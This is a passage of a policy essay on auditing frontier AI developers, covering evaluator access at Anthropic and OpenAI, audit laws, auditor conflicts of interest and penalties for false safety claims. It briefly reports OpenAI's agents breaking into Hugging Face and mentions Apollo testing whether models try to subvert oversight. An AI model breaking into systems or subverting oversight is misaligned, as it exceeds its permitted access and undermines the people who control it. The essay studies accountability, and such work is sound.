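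Readers can't fully check that estimate. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, in a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

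### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to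 publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with its own scope.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model design; narrow redactions |
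| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models; no publication of results on internal-only models |
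| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under an unusual rule described by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee's hint is often the only way to find out that a record is missing.

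None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may also have to wait to publish because OpenAI wants time to fix the problems they find, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole if it has a limit.

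OpenAI's agreements suit checks of particular claims, such as whether its alignment tests are sound. On paper, Anthropic's terms are better for checking completeness, because evaluators can examine areas nobody directed them to. But METR began work under those terms only in October, and neither company's new arrangement had a long record by early December.

Access doesn't help auditors much without time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at the company. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. An auditor of a large developer will probably face the same shortage of time every year.

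### Auditors that governments ask for

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits by law. From 2028, each large developer will have to be audited every year and publish a redacted version of the result. But an auditor who compared a company's conduct with the company's own framework could give a clean report to a company that had promised very little.

The White House has a voluntary scheme with earlier deadlines. On 29 September President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI says its four assessments also support its commitments under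 the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The dates are in the wrong order because the companies will have auditors a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against. They will have negotiated the auditors' fees and scope before anyone knows how much work the standard requires. The EU made a similar mistake when it applied the SFDR almost two years before its reporting templates took effect. A one-month gap will do much less damage, unless the standards are delayed.

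An audit of internal controls can establish that a company has a procedure for approving new models and follows it, but not that the approved models are safe. The audit is therefore useful alongside a check of the test results, but it is a poor substitute for one.

Singapore's approach is to accredit AI testers, much as it already approves the laboratories that check smart devices for its security label. A public body examines a tester's skills, methods and independence before the tester starts work. Accreditation matters most for labels, because hundreds of small sellers will need assessors and can't easily judge them. An accredited tester can still do a particular job badly, so the accrediting body should also repeat some of the tests. It will need to renew accreditation often, because a laboratory that was good at testing chatbots in 2025 may not know how to test agents that work alone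 for days.

### When the checked company pays

Most auditors get their fees from the companies they check, and an auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client. If the fee is $2 million a year and clients usually stay for ten years, refusing could cost the auditor $20 million.

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Companies still pay their own auditors, but in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner to rotate every five years, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a board committee, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

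Credit raters have the same conflict of interest, and their reform went less far. Companies that sell bonds pay for the ratings and can shop around for a good one. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign raters to many of these securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never set up such a board.

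Good evidence that assigning auditors works comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had someone re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then polluted less, which suggests that false reports had been protecting them.

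METR avoids part of the conflict of interest. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies supply access and computing credits. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. But both companies chose their own evaluators, and even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to do its work, so it may soften a finding to get invited back.

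OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods meant to stop assessors from moving straight into related jobs. These rules address individuals' conflicts more than organisations'. Goodfire's work for OpenAI, for instance, looks more like consulting than auditing, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may be valuable, but readers shouldn't count it as an independent check.

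Applied to AI, the Gujarat design would require every large developer to pay a levy, and a regulator would pick the auditor, set the fee and repeat a few tests. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do the work. METR already appears on both companies' lists, and a random draw among three or four evaluators that all have ties to the developers wouldn't remove much of the conflict of interest. A regulator could choose the auditor itself at first and switch to random assignment once there are more evaluators.

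### What a false statement costs

California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to publish a required document, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

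A company counts as large if its annual revenue is over $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. If the state catches one false statement in ten, the expected fine is $100,000, or 0.02%. The fine matters even less to a bigger company. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 16 minutes.

Suppose a developer makes $5 million in profit from contracts it won with a false test result. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make the lie unprofitable. If audits raised the chance to one in two, the fine would have to exceed $10 million. A $1 million fine would leave the lie profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. The state could treat each false document as a separate violation, but it would need more than five $1 million fines to exceed the profit.

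Under the AI Act, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving officials incorrect information. It could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, and a one-in-ten chance of paying that much would be a serious cost.

A company that lies in a safety report may lose customers as well as being fined, and a false statement to investors can lead to legal claims much larger than the fines. Detection also depends heavily on employees, who often know a figure is false long before an auditor does. SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers from retaliation and lets them sue. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and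 they dispute the company's account. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Cases over exaggerated AI claims

For several years, American authorities have punished false claims about AI under laws that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any deceptive claim that would affect a consumer's decision. In 2024 it settled with Evolv, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC said that Evolv had exaggerated how well its scanners detected weapons, and that one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but included no fine. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for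 detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when tests found it was 53% accurate on general text.

In these cases someone could test the product and compare the result with the advertisement. "Our assistant is safe" is much harder to disprove, which is another reason to define the word. The FTC also usually can't collect a fine for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. A rule on AI safety claims would let it fine a seller for a first violation.

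The SEC polices what companies tell investors. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after the SEC said they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when call-centre workers did almost all the work. None of these cases concerned a frontier developer's safety tests.

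| Law | Who can sue | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| FTC Act | The FTC | A deceptive claim that would affect buyers |
| State consumer protection laws | Attorneys general, and in many states buyers | Deception; buyers usually have to show that they lost money |
| Lanham Act | Competitors | False advertising that hurt their business |
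| Securities fraud law | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold shares | A material falsehood, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show a loss |

Nobody in the table represents third parties harmed by a model. A hospital attacked with a model's help could sue under ordinary liability law, but because it had not relied on anything the developer published, a false safety report would probably serve only as evidence. Attorneys general come closest to acting for these victims, as in California's suit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

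### Whether liability makes companies say less

Companies can avoid liability for false statements by making fewer statements. In June 2024 Canada's parliament required businesses to have evidence for their environmental claims, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for deceptive ones. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, promptly removed the content from its website. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped a sustainable finance target, citing the new law. Probably only some of the withdrawn material was misleading, and outsiders can't now tell how much. Later that year the government proposed to weaken the rules.

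In 2018, the accounting researchers Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found that after some American states made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on a company's behalf, companies there published more forecasts and filed more voluntary notices. Fear of lawsuits seems to have led companies to withhold some information.

A label rule can discourage true claims because the seller can always drop the claim. Suppose developer A thinks that the word "safe" brings in $2 million a year. Its lawyers estimate a 3% chance that a court will find the word misleading, at a cost of $100 million. The expected cost is $3 million, so A deletes the word, even though it would have been true 97 times out of 100. If courts treated the label as good evidence that the claim wasn't misleading, the chance of losing would fall below 3%.

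Under a disclosure duty, A can still delete the word, but it must report its 2% failure rate, and C must report its 30%. The duty covers only what it specifies. If it requires a description, a nervous company will write a vague one. If it requires the share of 600 standard requests that the model answered, the company has little room to be vague.

Legislators also have to penalize leaving a figure out at least as heavily as getting it wrong. If C expects to lose $20 million in sales by publishing its 30%, it would rather pay a single $1 million fine for not filing. A fine that grows every day until C files would remove that option. Honest errors need more protection, because developers have a reason to measure as little as the law allows if a miscalculation carries the same penalty as a lie. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a sensible model. A developer that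 publishes its method and margin of error, and corrects mistakes when it finds them, should rarely have to pay a fine.
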